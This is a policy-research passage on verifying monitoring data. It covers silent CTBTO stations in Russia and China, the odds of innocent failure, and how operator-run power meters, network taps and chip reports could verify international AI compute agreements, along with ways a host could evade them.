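The signatures would have mattered more if China had defended itself with records from its own stations. Other governments would then have needed to know that the data were unaltered and that the sensors had been working properly. The United States had already complained about access to Chinese seismic data. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 State Department report that China had been blocking the CTBTO's access to its sensors.

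## When a host stops sending data

The American complaint about China concerned data that never arrived, a problem that signatures do little to address. *Data availability*, the share of the required data that reaches the IDC, is independent of authenticity. A station that sends one day's data in ten, all correctly signed, has 10 per cent availability but no authenticity problem. Analysts can see from the signed time stamps which days are missing, but they cannot reconstruct the missing measurements from the signatures on the data before and after.

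### How much data normally arrives

Unchanging signals have not counted towards availability since 2013, according to *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015). A host that unplugged a seismometer but kept transmitting would therefore lose availability, just as if it had cut the link. Radionuclide data count only after the IDC's analysts have reviewed and categorised them.

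The table compares the requirements with Nikolova and colleagues' averages for 2014 and CTBTO's averages for certified stations in 2024.

| Network | Required | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.70% | 87.82% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% (90% for some older stations) | 86.07% | 84.14% |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.78% | 84.52% |
| Infrasound | 98% | 97.68% | 97.54% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 95% | 83.01% | 95.53% |

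Only the particle stations met their requirement in 2024. Primary seismic stations were missing an average of about 45 days of data, but individual stations may have varied widely. If five of the 45 had sent nothing all year, they would account for most of the shortfall.

Many interruptions have ordinary causes. CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers* (2013) mentions harsh climates, unreliable power and extreme remoteness. Outages in the communications network cause further losses. The network was available 96.6 per cent of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5 per cent. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance work at certain stations. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.60 per cent.

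A gap at one station is therefore weak evidence of anything. In August 2019, however, several stations in one country stopped sending data within days of an accident they were well placed to detect.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On the morning of 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at Nyonoksa, a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea coast. One seismic and three infrasound IMS stations recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. In Severodvinsk, a city 25 kilometres to the east, the radiation level rose from about 0.11 microsieverts an hour to a peak of 2 and was back to normal by early afternoon.

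Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, said two days later that five of its employees had died in an accident involving "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

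A missile engine failure is not a nuclear test, so the treaty does not forbid it. But a radionuclide station measures whatever particles its filter catches, and the mix of radioactive substances in them could help foreign experts work out what kind of device exploded.

Russia had seven working radionuclide stations in the network. The two nearest to the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. By 13 August only two of the seven were still sending data. By 20 August two more had resumed, and three were still not transmitting.

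Lassina Zerbo, then head of the test-ban organisation in Vienna, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried particles from Nyonoksa. The table lists the University of Vienna's interpretation of the simulation alongside the dates of the outages. Those dates come from Webb, Reuters, and Bushuev and Lasica's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019). Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) identifies the two stations that kept working.

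| Station | Simulated arrival of the plume | Stopped sending | Status on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August, 12:00 UTC | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov | 11 August, 12:00 UTC | 10 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, 18:00 UTC | 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino | Outside the map | 13 August | Sending again |
| Peleduy | Not reported | By 13 August | Sending again |
| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Not near the plume | Did not stop | Sending |

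Michael Schöppner, a risk researcher in Vienna, told Bushuev and Lasica that the pattern could indicate a deliberate shutdown, because the silent stations were the ones in the path of the air from Severodvinsk. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo match that path closely, but Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, fits less well. The University of Vienna thought the plume might have reached Bilibino between 15 and 18 August, but this was a guess, because the simulation did not cover that area.

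Dubna stopped transmitting before it could have measured any of the plume, because a radionuclide station takes roughly two to three days to collect and measure a sample. The early date does not count against a deliberate shutdown, since anyone with a weather forecast could have predicted that the plume was coming.

### Two explanations from Moscow

A CTBTO spokeswoman said on 19 August that Russian officials had reported "communication and network issues" at Dubna and Kirov. The Russian Defence Ministry, which operates both stations, did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

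The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, took a different position. According to Webb, he told the Interfax news agency that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the organisation's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. Peskov said he did not know whom the stations reported to.

Both explanations could be true. But a government whose network had broken down would not have needed to assert a right to withhold the data. Ryabkov may only have been answering the criticism in the press, however, and in his reported remarks he did not admit that Russia had cut the transmission.

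On the same day, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "currently backfilling data", meaning they were sending measurements stored during the outage. RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) quotes his thanks to the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation" and notes that the CTBTO did not comment that day on the other two stations it had named earlier. None of these reports confirms that Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo, the three stations with the best chance of detecting the plume, ever delivered the missing days of data.

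Anne Pellegrino, of Middlebury's James Martin Center, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations had probably kept recording data without sending it to Vienna.

Late delivery does not fully repair a gap in the data, even when every signature is valid. A signature shows that the station's token signed a message, but not when. A host that had sole access to the station for ten days could in principle put a clean filter in the detector, set the clock back and have the token sign the result. A laboratory abroad could ask to remeasure the original filter, but the host would have had that filter for the same ten days.

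### What foreign stations could replace

Jeffrey Lewis, also of Middlebury, told Reuters that withholding the data was pointless, because the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". He was right that Russia could not hide the explosion, which several stations had already recorded. But withholding data may have done more to hide the make-up of the plume. In the simulation, the plume travelled almost entirely over Russian territory and did not reach a station abroad until 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia.

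By then much of the radioactive evidence would have decayed. Russia's weather service later reported four radioactive substances in Severodvinsk, including strontium-91, which loses half its radioactivity about every 9.7 hours. About a fiftieth of it would have remained when the plume reached Dubna, and less than a ten-millionth when it reached Ulaanbaatar, even if the plume had not thinned on the way. According to Meduza, the CTBTO did not report what the stations in Mongolia and northern China had measured.

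The weather service's list complicates the case for a cover-up. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, points out that the four substances confirm nuclear fission, which Russian officials had not directly acknowledged. He also thinks the list is too short to reveal much about the engine. The government released some of the facts, but its stations that had stopped sending data might have supplied more.

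### The odds of an innocent failure

Pollack reports that a colleague, the James Martin Center scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, calculated how likely it was that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of one another. Pollack gives no figure but says it was extraordinarily unlikely, and even less likely so soon after a nearby radiological accident.

A simple sum shows why, and also how much depends on the word "independently". Suppose each of the seven stations is down 5 per cent of the time, which is close to the average for particle stations in 2024. There are 21 ways to choose five stations out of seven, seven ways to choose six and one way to choose all seven. On a given day, the chance that five or more are down is:

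21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

That is 6 in a million. The chance that it happens on at least one of the ten days after an accident is at most 60 in a million.

The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. In 2014 the average particle station was missing about 17 per cent of its data. With that figure the same formula gives 0.22 per cent, more than 300 times the result with 5 per cent. Neither average describes the Russian stations in particular, and an analyst would first want to know how reliable they normally are.

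Whether the stations fail independently matters even more. Suppose all seven send their data through one shared link that fails 1 per cent of the time. Every station goes silent when the link fails, so the chance that at least five are silent at once is about 1 per cent, with separate station failures adding almost nothing.

To see what this does to the inference, imagine an analyst who thought beforehand that there was a 1 per cent chance of Russia deliberately silencing at least five stations. The analyst then learns that at least five are silent. If q is the chance of an innocent outage on that scale, the probability that Russia did it deliberately becomes:

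0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q)

| Assumption about innocent failures | q | Probability of a deliberate shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each station down 5% of the time | 0.0006% | 99.9% |
| Independent, each station down 17% of the time | 0.22% | 82% |
| As in the first row, plus a shared link down 1% of the time | 1% | 50% |

The starting figure of 1 per cent is arbitrary, and a different one would change the last column. But the same silence leads to near-certainty under one assumption and roughly even odds under another.

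A shared link is plausible. CTBTO says that eight signatory states, which it does not name, run their own local part of the communications network. If Russia was one of them in 2019, several of its stations may have depended on the same equipment.

Still, a single broken link does not explain the Russian outage well. Ussuriysk and Kamchatka kept sending, so the link could not have served all seven stations. If it served only the other five, they should have stopped together, but Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped three days after Dubna and Kirov. There would have to have been at least two faults, or one that spread, and they would have had to coincide by chance with the plume's arrival at three stations. William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official quoted by the Stimson Center, called the failure of several sites at once "at least an odd coincidence". A deliberate shutdown is more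 likely, but no published evidence proves it.

Even if we knew the answer for certain, we still wouldn't know the motive. Pollack suggests two possible motives, either to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home or to keep foreigners from learning about the engine. Neither involves a nuclear test. A host may cut off a sensor's data to protect a secret that the treaty allows it to keep, and other states then lose the evidence that it was not testing a weapon.

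### The Chinese interruptions

China's stations stopped sending data for longer, apparently over a contract. They had been slow to join the network. In 2013, when ten of its 11 stations were already working, China agreed with the secretariat to proceed with sending data to Vienna. The first station received its certificate only in December 2016, according to CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, which also lists China's facility agreement as still "to be concluded".

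In April 2020 the US State Department published a summary of its annual report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. The summary accused China of "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations" and gave this as one of several reasons for concern about Chinese nuclear testing. The others included heavy digging at the Lop Nur test site and the use of chambers to contain explosions.

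A CTBTO spokeswoman quoted in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* gave a different account. She said that all the certified Chinese stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after their testing and certification ended, while the secretariat was still negotiating post-certification contracts with the operators. The two sides concluded the talks in August 2019, and all five stations resumed transmitting. She said there had been virtually no interruption since September of that year.

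Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, takes this to mean that the interruptions were part of the normal process of certifying stations. That reading is generous, because the stations had already been certified and they sent no data for at least seven months, possibly as many as 20. A contract negotiation alone need not stop a working instrument from transmitting.

The American word "blocking" goes too far in the other direction, because it implies that China wanted to hide something, and the summary, as reported, offers no evidence of that. The spokeswoman did not say who had decided to stop the data or why. The operators may have been unwilling to work without a contract, or the government may have withheld the data to get better terms. Asked about the American charges, China's foreign ministry said that the country supported the treaty's purpose and had contributed to the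 organisation's work. The reply that Kimball quotes does not mention the interruption.

The Chinese case also shows the limits of the calculation above. If five stations fail independently and each is down 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are down together is 3 in 10 million. An analyst could correctly have ruled out five separate breakdowns. But an analyst who then concluded that China was hiding a test would have overlooked the contracts, which affected every station at once. Dubna and Kirov likewise had a single operator, so one order or one dispute could have stopped both.

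The spokeswoman spoke two months before the alleged test of 22 June 2020, so her statement does not show whether the Chinese stations were sending data that day.

### No duty to transmit, for now

Once the treaty is in force, hosts will have to send data. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires primary seismic stations to send uninterrupted data to the IDC and auxiliary stations to make theirs available immediately on request. Each party also undertakes to cooperate on radionuclide monitoring.

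None of this is binding yet, as a CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to Bushuev and Lasica. Zerbo's message of thanks also referred to the network's "provisional operation". Ryabkov was therefore right about the treaty, even though Russia had ratified it in 2000.

His claim applies less fully where a contract exists. The secretariat has post-certification contracts or similar arrangements for 170 certified stations and xenon systems, and an operator that takes its money accepts duties in return. Bushuev and Lasica report that the CTBTO funds the stations in Russia. In principle the secretariat could stop paying for a station that sends no data, but the money also pays for the maintenance the station would need to resume sending it.

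### What the secretariat can do

In practice the secretariat treats missing data as a fault to repair. Its staff help operators find the cause and ask them for the stored data. In 2025 it gave remote or on-site support to more than 130 stations and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or might soon fail, according to CTBTO. One of these stations was in Russia. The secretariat was also replacing equipment at Peleduy and Bilibino that year, and it held a course in Dubna for the operators of Russian seismic and other waveform stations.

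This help can also test a host's explanation for missing data. If the host blames a broken link, accepting a replacement should bring the data back, and refusing one makes the explanation harder to believe. But the help requires the host's consent, and equipment can be slow to clear customs. Only 42 of the 89 host states have a facility agreement or arrangement in force, which would exempt the secretariat from taxes and duties.

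Publicity is the other means available now. Zerbo named the silent Russian stations and published the path of the plume, which let outsiders compare the two. Ukrinform's *Ukraine concerned about lack of data after radioactive incident in Russia* shows that at least one other signatory then raised the matter in public. Two stations resumed within two days of his first message. The timing suggests that the attention may have helped, but a repair already under way could also explain it. The publicity also led Russia to accuse the organisation of meddling. A secretariat that relies on operators' goodwill cannot do this often, which may be why Zerbo praised the operators so warmly two days later.

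If the treaty entered into force, the host would have to transmit data, and the secretariat's right of access to the station would no longer depend on a separate arrangement. With that right, the secretariat's technicians could have examined the alleged network fault at Dubna themselves. States could also raise their concerns through the treaty's consultation and clarification process.

An on-site inspection would be less useful when a station stops sending data. Its sole purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion has taken place and to gather facts about who was responsible, so no state could request one just to find out why the data stopped. Inspectors also need a place to search, and without the station's seismic record they would have one only if stations elsewhere had detected the event.

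## Sensors run by AI data center operators

A nuclear explosion lasts only a moment, so a station that goes offline for ten days can miss it. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and it happens at a known location if the host has declared its data centers. Sensors for an AI agreement would therefore monitor declared data centers from the inside, where the company or state being inspected runs nearly everything.

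An AI data center holds thousands of specialised chips joined by a fast network. The chips do two main kinds of work. *Training* creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. *Inference* runs the finished model, for example to answer users' questions.

### What an agreement would need to know

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that inspectors would have to detect two kinds of violation: data centers that exceed agreed limits, and training runs that break rules on their size, data or methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would start by tracking the chips. They think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few factories make the chips and distant sites can increasingly work together as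 one data center. At a declared site, inspectors would then want to know how many chips there are, whether any leave, and what kind of work they do.

Inspectors would not have to explain every hour of every chip's work. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs by 2024 according to Wasil and colleagues, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A forbidden run then needs at least:

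10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A data center with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days. Over a year it has 87.6 million chip-hours available. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 4.4 million are too few for a forbidden run, but if they can account for only 90 per cent, the remaining 8.8 million are enough. This method, known as *compute accounting*, depends on sensors to show how many chip-hours there were and what they were used for.

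### Four kinds of sensor

The table sets out the main candidates. A rack is a cabinet that holds several servers, each with a few chips.

| Sensor | What it measures | Who would naturally run it | Where a signature could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Electricity used by a building, a rack or a chip | The operator, which has to manage power and cooling anyway | In the meter, as soon as it has digitised a reading |
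| Network tap | Data passing between chips, or between the site and the outside | The operator's network staff | In the tap, on a hash of the traffic |
| Camera | People and equipment entering, leaving or moving about | The operator's security staff | In the camera, before the video leaves it |
| Chip's own report | The chip's location or activity | The operator, which controls the chip's surroundings and software | In the chip, with a private key stored there |

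A meter that measures a site's total power use puts an upper limit on how much computing the site can have done. Wasil and colleagues caution that this coarse measurement may reveal only large violations. Readings from single racks or chips contain more information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three signs of undeclared work: the declared work runs more slowly than necessary, the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or their pattern of power use differs from the expected one.

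A host could try to imitate the expected pattern. Scher and Thiergart think a state could accept a 20 per cent slowdown in training to make it look like inference. They suggest that an inspector read the program once while recording the chips' power use, then compare later measurements with that baseline. The inspector would need at least brief access to code that the host may regard as one of its most valuable secrets.

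Researchers have begun to test the idea on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data center chip, taken with sensors from the company Amodo Design. Its references include a set of recordings in which training is hidden in work declared as inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to identify a chip's work from side channels, the physical traces that the work leaves. Success with one type of chip would not show how well the method works when many chips share a meter and the host has rewritten its programs to defeat it.

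**Network taps.** Chips training one model together must exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links to the outside.

If a model has 100 billion internal numbers of two bytes each, ordinary training across pods requires each pod to share about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. A link limited to one megabyte a second would take over two days to carry one such exchange, though it could send users more than 150,000 words of text a second. A tap on the link can show that the host is keeping to the limit, without anyone reading the host's code. However, the limit would hinder permitted work with images and video, and newer training methods may need to exchange less data.

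*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a more thorough use of taps, with one on every wire between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility examine them. A separate gateway would block messages hidden in the traffic's timing or address labels, which later checks of the hashed data would not catch. The system is still a design, and the paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

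**Cameras.** A camera over a loading bay can show chips leaving, and one inside the hall can show someone changing the cables that limit a pod's links. Neither shows what the chips are calculating. *Multi-Layered Video Authentication for Treaty Inspection Regimes* (Weber, 2022) describes a Sandia project to insert authentication data into a remote camera's video in real time. This would let inspectors detect later editing, but someone could still block the camera's view.

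**The chips' own reports.** A chip could help prove its location by signing replies to requests from servers around the world. If a server receives a correct reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, anyone who extracted the chip's private key could sign replies from somewhere else.

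NVIDIA's H100 chips already contain a private key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a determined state. Baker and colleagues have similar doubts about AI chips in general, because low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware and faults built into a chip usually cannot be repaired. By their figures, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore give much of their attention to separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone and add to existing chips.

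### Who would own and install the equipment

None of these proposals leaves the sensors entirely to the operator. Scher and Thiergart come closest in suggesting that operators could give international inspectors access to data centers' existing cameras, but they think inspectors would more likely install their own. They expect existing fences and cameras to be enough for the site's boundary if both sides can monitor them jointly. They cite the precedent of START, the American–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which provided for continuous monitoring at certain facilities.

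If the operator supplies the camera, inspectors have to trust the operator that the video is live and unaltered, unless the camera signs its own pictures. If inspectors bring their own camera, the operator has to worry about what else it records.

Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, companies would keep their chips, though gathering them in a few closely watched buildings might help. Each company would register its chips, and inspectors would check random samples. Scher and Thiergart also describe an enclosure around a chip and a small security processor, which would disable the chip in response to tampering. They estimate that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Both sides would have to believe that nobody had built a backdoor into it.

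Baker and colleagues pay more attention to how two suspicious states could accept the same device. They want all parties to use one simple, published design, perhaps developed jointly. The host would oversee manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some apart to look for spying equipment. It would also restrict what the devices could transmit. The inspecting side would want tamper-evident enclosures and a supply chain it trusted, and would routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures.

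Sampling saves work but can miss a violation. Suppose a site has 320 meters and the host has tampered with ten of them. If inspectors examine 30 chosen at random and always recognise tampering, they have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. A second visit with a fresh sample would raise this to 86 per cent.

Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small may require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One for each rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

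No international agreement in force appears to require any of these sensors. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues were still writing about preparing for "potential" agreements, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. The closest working examples come from nuclear facilities.

### Copying an operator's signal

Nuclear inspectors check that material from civil facilities does not go into weapons. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, they normally rely on measurements fully independent of the operator's. But a factory has its own scales and scanners, and their readings can help explain something odd in the inspectors' data.

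The European Commission and Sandia therefore developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for *secure branching*, which gives inspectors a signed copy of the signal from an instrument that the operator owns and uses. *AS41* (Thomas and Hymel, 2016) describes the hardware. A small box sits on the cable between the instrument and the operator's computer, and the operator's wires run straight through it. A circuit inside reads the passing signal and sends a copy through a one-way isolator to a small computer. This computer adds the time and the box's identity, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is working.

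*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what each side wanted. The inspectors asked for a complete and exact copy of the data that nobody could alter or eavesdrop on, and enough context to interpret it. The operator wanted a box that fitted standard equipment, could not send anything into the plant's own system and would do no harm if it failed. The operator also had to be able to bypass it at any time, for any reason.

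The right to bypass the box makes the box easier for a plant to accept, but an operator could use that right to withhold readings. If the operator reconnected the cable around the box, the box would still have power and could keep sending heartbeats. The inspectors would receive no readings, just as they would on a day when nothing passed over the scale.

Sandia tested the prototypes with a program that imitated an operator's equipment. The program sent the same data with the box attached, with it removed and with it switched off, and compared the results. The testers also tried to send data from the box into the operator's line. They ran the box for weeks or months, and at high data rates. They found and fixed several software bugs, and the prototypes then passed every test.

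The analysis found one problem that the testers could not reproduce. The sender and the EDAS box keep time with separate clocks, which can drift apart, so the box might occasionally misread a binary digit. An error in the last decimal place of a weight would hardly matter, but one wrong binary digit could turn a P in a barcode into a Q. The box cannot request a repeat of a damaged message, as ordinary equipment can, because the operator has insisted that it only receive data. The signature would not reveal the error either, because the box would sign the data after misreading it.

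### Nine months at a fuel factory

Sandia and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, then tried two boxes at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel factory in England. The boxes were at an entrance for cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used to make nuclear fuel. One copied the output of a barcode scanner, and the other copied the output of a scale.

*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues) reports that in nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events, and that all the copies matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

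The trial showed that accurate signed copies of readings can be made without disturbing the facility. It was less informative about dishonest operators, because the copies would match the operator's records even if the scale were badly adjusted. The operator and the project team had also agreed to place the box some way from the scale, where it copied the output of a control unit. The scale sent readings to this unit continuously, but the unit passed one on only when the plant's system requested it. A cheating operator could therefore have altered readings before they reached the box, or moved a cylinder without requesting a reading.

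The physical protection was also unfinished. In its plans before the trial, Sandia National Laboratories (2014) still listed a tamper-indicating enclosure among "future considerations".

Copied readings also need interpreting. A single weight does not show whether a cylinder is full or empty, or arriving or leaving. But if the same barcode appeared with a weight of 2,900 kilograms in March and 650 in April, the inspectors could infer that 2,250 kilograms had probably stayed in the factory. Months of such calculations would give a fairly good measure of the plant's output, which the operator might consider confidential. An AI company would have the same worry about readings that seemed harmless individually.

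Progress was slow, even though the device only copies the signal on a cable. The project's first draft agreement dates from June 2006, and the trial ended in November 2015. Prototypes for a commercial version were still in progress in mid-2016.

### A foreign-supplied device in a weapons plant

At Springfields, the inspectors' device copied readings from the operator's own instruments. In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States completed an exercise on the opposite case, in which inspectors bring their own sensor into a secret facility. It took place at the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The exercise simulated the verification of nuclear disarmament (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023, *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration*).

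The host had to satisfy itself that the device was safe and would not leak secrets. The project calls this "certification", which differs from the secretariat's certification of an IMS station. The inspectors had to be able to trust the device's data afterwards. These aims can conflict, because a host that opens a device to look for a hidden transmitter can also modify it. The inspectors therefore need some way to check it again. The exercise examined how the host's procedures affected the inspectors' confidence.

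The device was Sandia National Laboratories' Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal for containers. It normally sends its data by radio, but the exercise used a wired version. Sandia's *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report* says that some uses do not need the flexibility of a radio link. A host worried about unexplained transmissions in its building may also find cable easier to accept.

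One of the three foreign partners supplied the seal to Y-12, which made the exercise more realistic. But the seal was an American design, the plant was American, and the four countries were partners. The operator of an American data center would have stronger reasons to be suspicious if asked to install a Chinese-built meter.

### Counting messages and erasing keys

The seal is one of several devices that can use Sandia's Secure Sensor Protocol. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, also lists door switches, motion detectors and cameras. The protocol has three rules:

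- The sensor signs all data at the source.
- Every message includes a counter that goes up by one each time.
- A tamper-indicating enclosure surrounds the sensor and destroys the private key when it detects tampering.

The counter reveals missing messages, as sequence numbers do in the IMS. The sensor signs the counter along with the data, so even a host that controls the computer relaying the data cannot drop a message and renumber the later ones.

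If the sensor erases its signing key before an intruder can copy it, the earlier signatures remain good evidence, and inspectors need not discard all the data since their last visit, as Baldwin's rule would otherwise require. This works only if the sensor detects the intrusion in time. A clumsy technician or a false alarm can also trigger the erasure, and the sensor then can't sign data until somebody installs a new key.

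Signing every message takes computing power, which is scarce in a small battery-powered device. Sandia built its own fast, low-power processor for ECDSA, the signature method also used in the IMS. A meter in a data center has mains power, so signing should be less of a problem there.

### A design modelled on the IMS

The IMS arrangement could be applied to AI data centers, with the operator running the sensors and an international body, here called the AI secretariat, supervising them. In a data center with 10,240 chips in 320 racks, for example, each rack would have a power meter, every link to the outside would have a network tap, and cameras would cover the doors and the loading bay. The chips might also report their own locations, but the design would not rely on those reports.

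1. **Declaration.** The host lists every chip by serial number and rack, every link to the outside, and the work it expects the chips to do.
2. **Equipment.** All hosts use the same published designs. The host owns the sensors, and the parties to the agreement pay for them through the AI secretariat's budget. Each sensor measures, digitises and signs inside one tamper-indicating enclosure. The host may take spare units apart before it accepts the rest.
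3. **Certification.** The AI secretariat's staff visit the site and count the chips. They trace the cables to make sure that no power or data bypasses a sensor, and test the meters with known loads. The sensors then run on trial for a month.
4. **Keys.** Each sensor's signing token generates its own key pair while the AI secretariat's staff and observers from two other states watch. Several registration officers have to approve each public key. The certificate ties it to one position, such as "site 4, rack 114, power meter".
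5. **Operation.** The operator maintains the sensors under a contract like those for certified IMS stations. Every ten seconds, each sensor signs a block with its readings, the time, a message counter and the state of its enclosure. The power meters alone produce about 2.8 million signatures a day.
6. **Checks.** The AI secretariat verifies the signatures, looks for gaps in the counters and compares the readings with the declared work. It can send a signed command for a calibration at a moment of its choosing. Its staff also return to examine a random sample of enclosures.
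7. **Changes.** The operator reports repairs in advance where possible. A replacement sensor needs a new key and certificate. If a sensor detects tampering and erases its key, the AI secretariat counts its data as missing until staff have inspected it and registered a new key.

The design differs from the IMS in who sees the data. States can share seismic records freely, but detailed power readings and network traffic could reveal how a company builds its models. The AI secretariat therefore receives only ten-second averages from the power meters in readable form. Detailed readings, traffic and video stay on site, and the sensors send out signed hashes of them. To examine a particular period, the secretariat requests the stored data and checks them against the hashes. The analysis takes place on a computer that both sides guard, and only the agreed result leaves the building.

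Other states receive the certificates, the signed hashes and the AI secretariat's findings. They can check that nobody has replaced the stored data since the sensors signed them, but they cannot repeat the analysis, whereas an NDC can do so with a seismic record. The basic design has one token per sensor, which the operator looks after. A state that wanted more assurance could ask to add its own signing device, as in Simmons's joined channels.

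## Does the case for host operation hold at a data center

The design above leaves the operator in charge of the sensors because the IMS leaves the host in charge of the stations. No treaty document fully explains why other states can rely on stations run by a host they distrust, but the evidence supports an argument with seven premises. The table shows whether each premise appears to hold at a data center. These verdicts are inferences, not published findings.

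| Premise | Does it hold at a data center? | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing makes later alteration detectable, whoever runs the sensor | Yes | Not needed |
| 2. The host cannot fully control what reaches the sensor | No | Inspecting the wiring, re-running declared work |
| 3. Sensors outside the host's control record the same event | Partly: they measure total power, not computing | Utility meters, heat images, chip records |
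| 4. Silence is noticed and costs something | Yes, if the agreement attaches a cost | A limit on silence, then a forced switch-off |
| 5. The data can be shared with every party | No | Sealed data, analysed on site |
| 6. A certifier can understand the station and keep up with changes to it | Yes for the meters, only partly for the computing | Testing new chips before the host installs them |
| 7. The network also sees undeclared activity | No | Tracking chips and inspecting suspected sites, with gaps |

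### Signing a power reading

A digital signature protects a power reading as well as it protects a seismic record. An operator who changed a stored reading from 50 MW to 45 MW would need the meter's private key to sign the new figure.

The first premise also holds at a data center. The operator has the meter within reach all year and may employ very good chip engineers, but the hosts of IMS stations have the same access to their tokens, and some of those hosts are nuclear powers. Certified security hardware has failed before. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip, in 2020. The same remedies apply in both settings. The device can erase its key when someone opens it, or a rival state can supply a second signing device, so that the operator would have to extract two keys.

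### What the operator can do behind the meter

A state can run machinery beside a seismometer, but it cannot stop an explosion's waves from travelling through the rock. The operator of a data center has far more control over what a power meter measures, because it chooses the cables, the chips and the programs. It can change what the chips compute while the meter still reads correctly, or route power around the meter.

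Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect, unforgeable power meter could not rule out. The meter cannot rule out all of it because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, they measured 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations and 19.5 for the most energy-intensive 32-bit ones. Even if inspectors could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied.

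An operator can exploit this range. It runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, lets the inspectors assume that the work was expensive, and spends the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at about 0.51 picojoules each. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of these two amounts:

- the energy limit, h × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26
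- the time limit, 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The 2 appears because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

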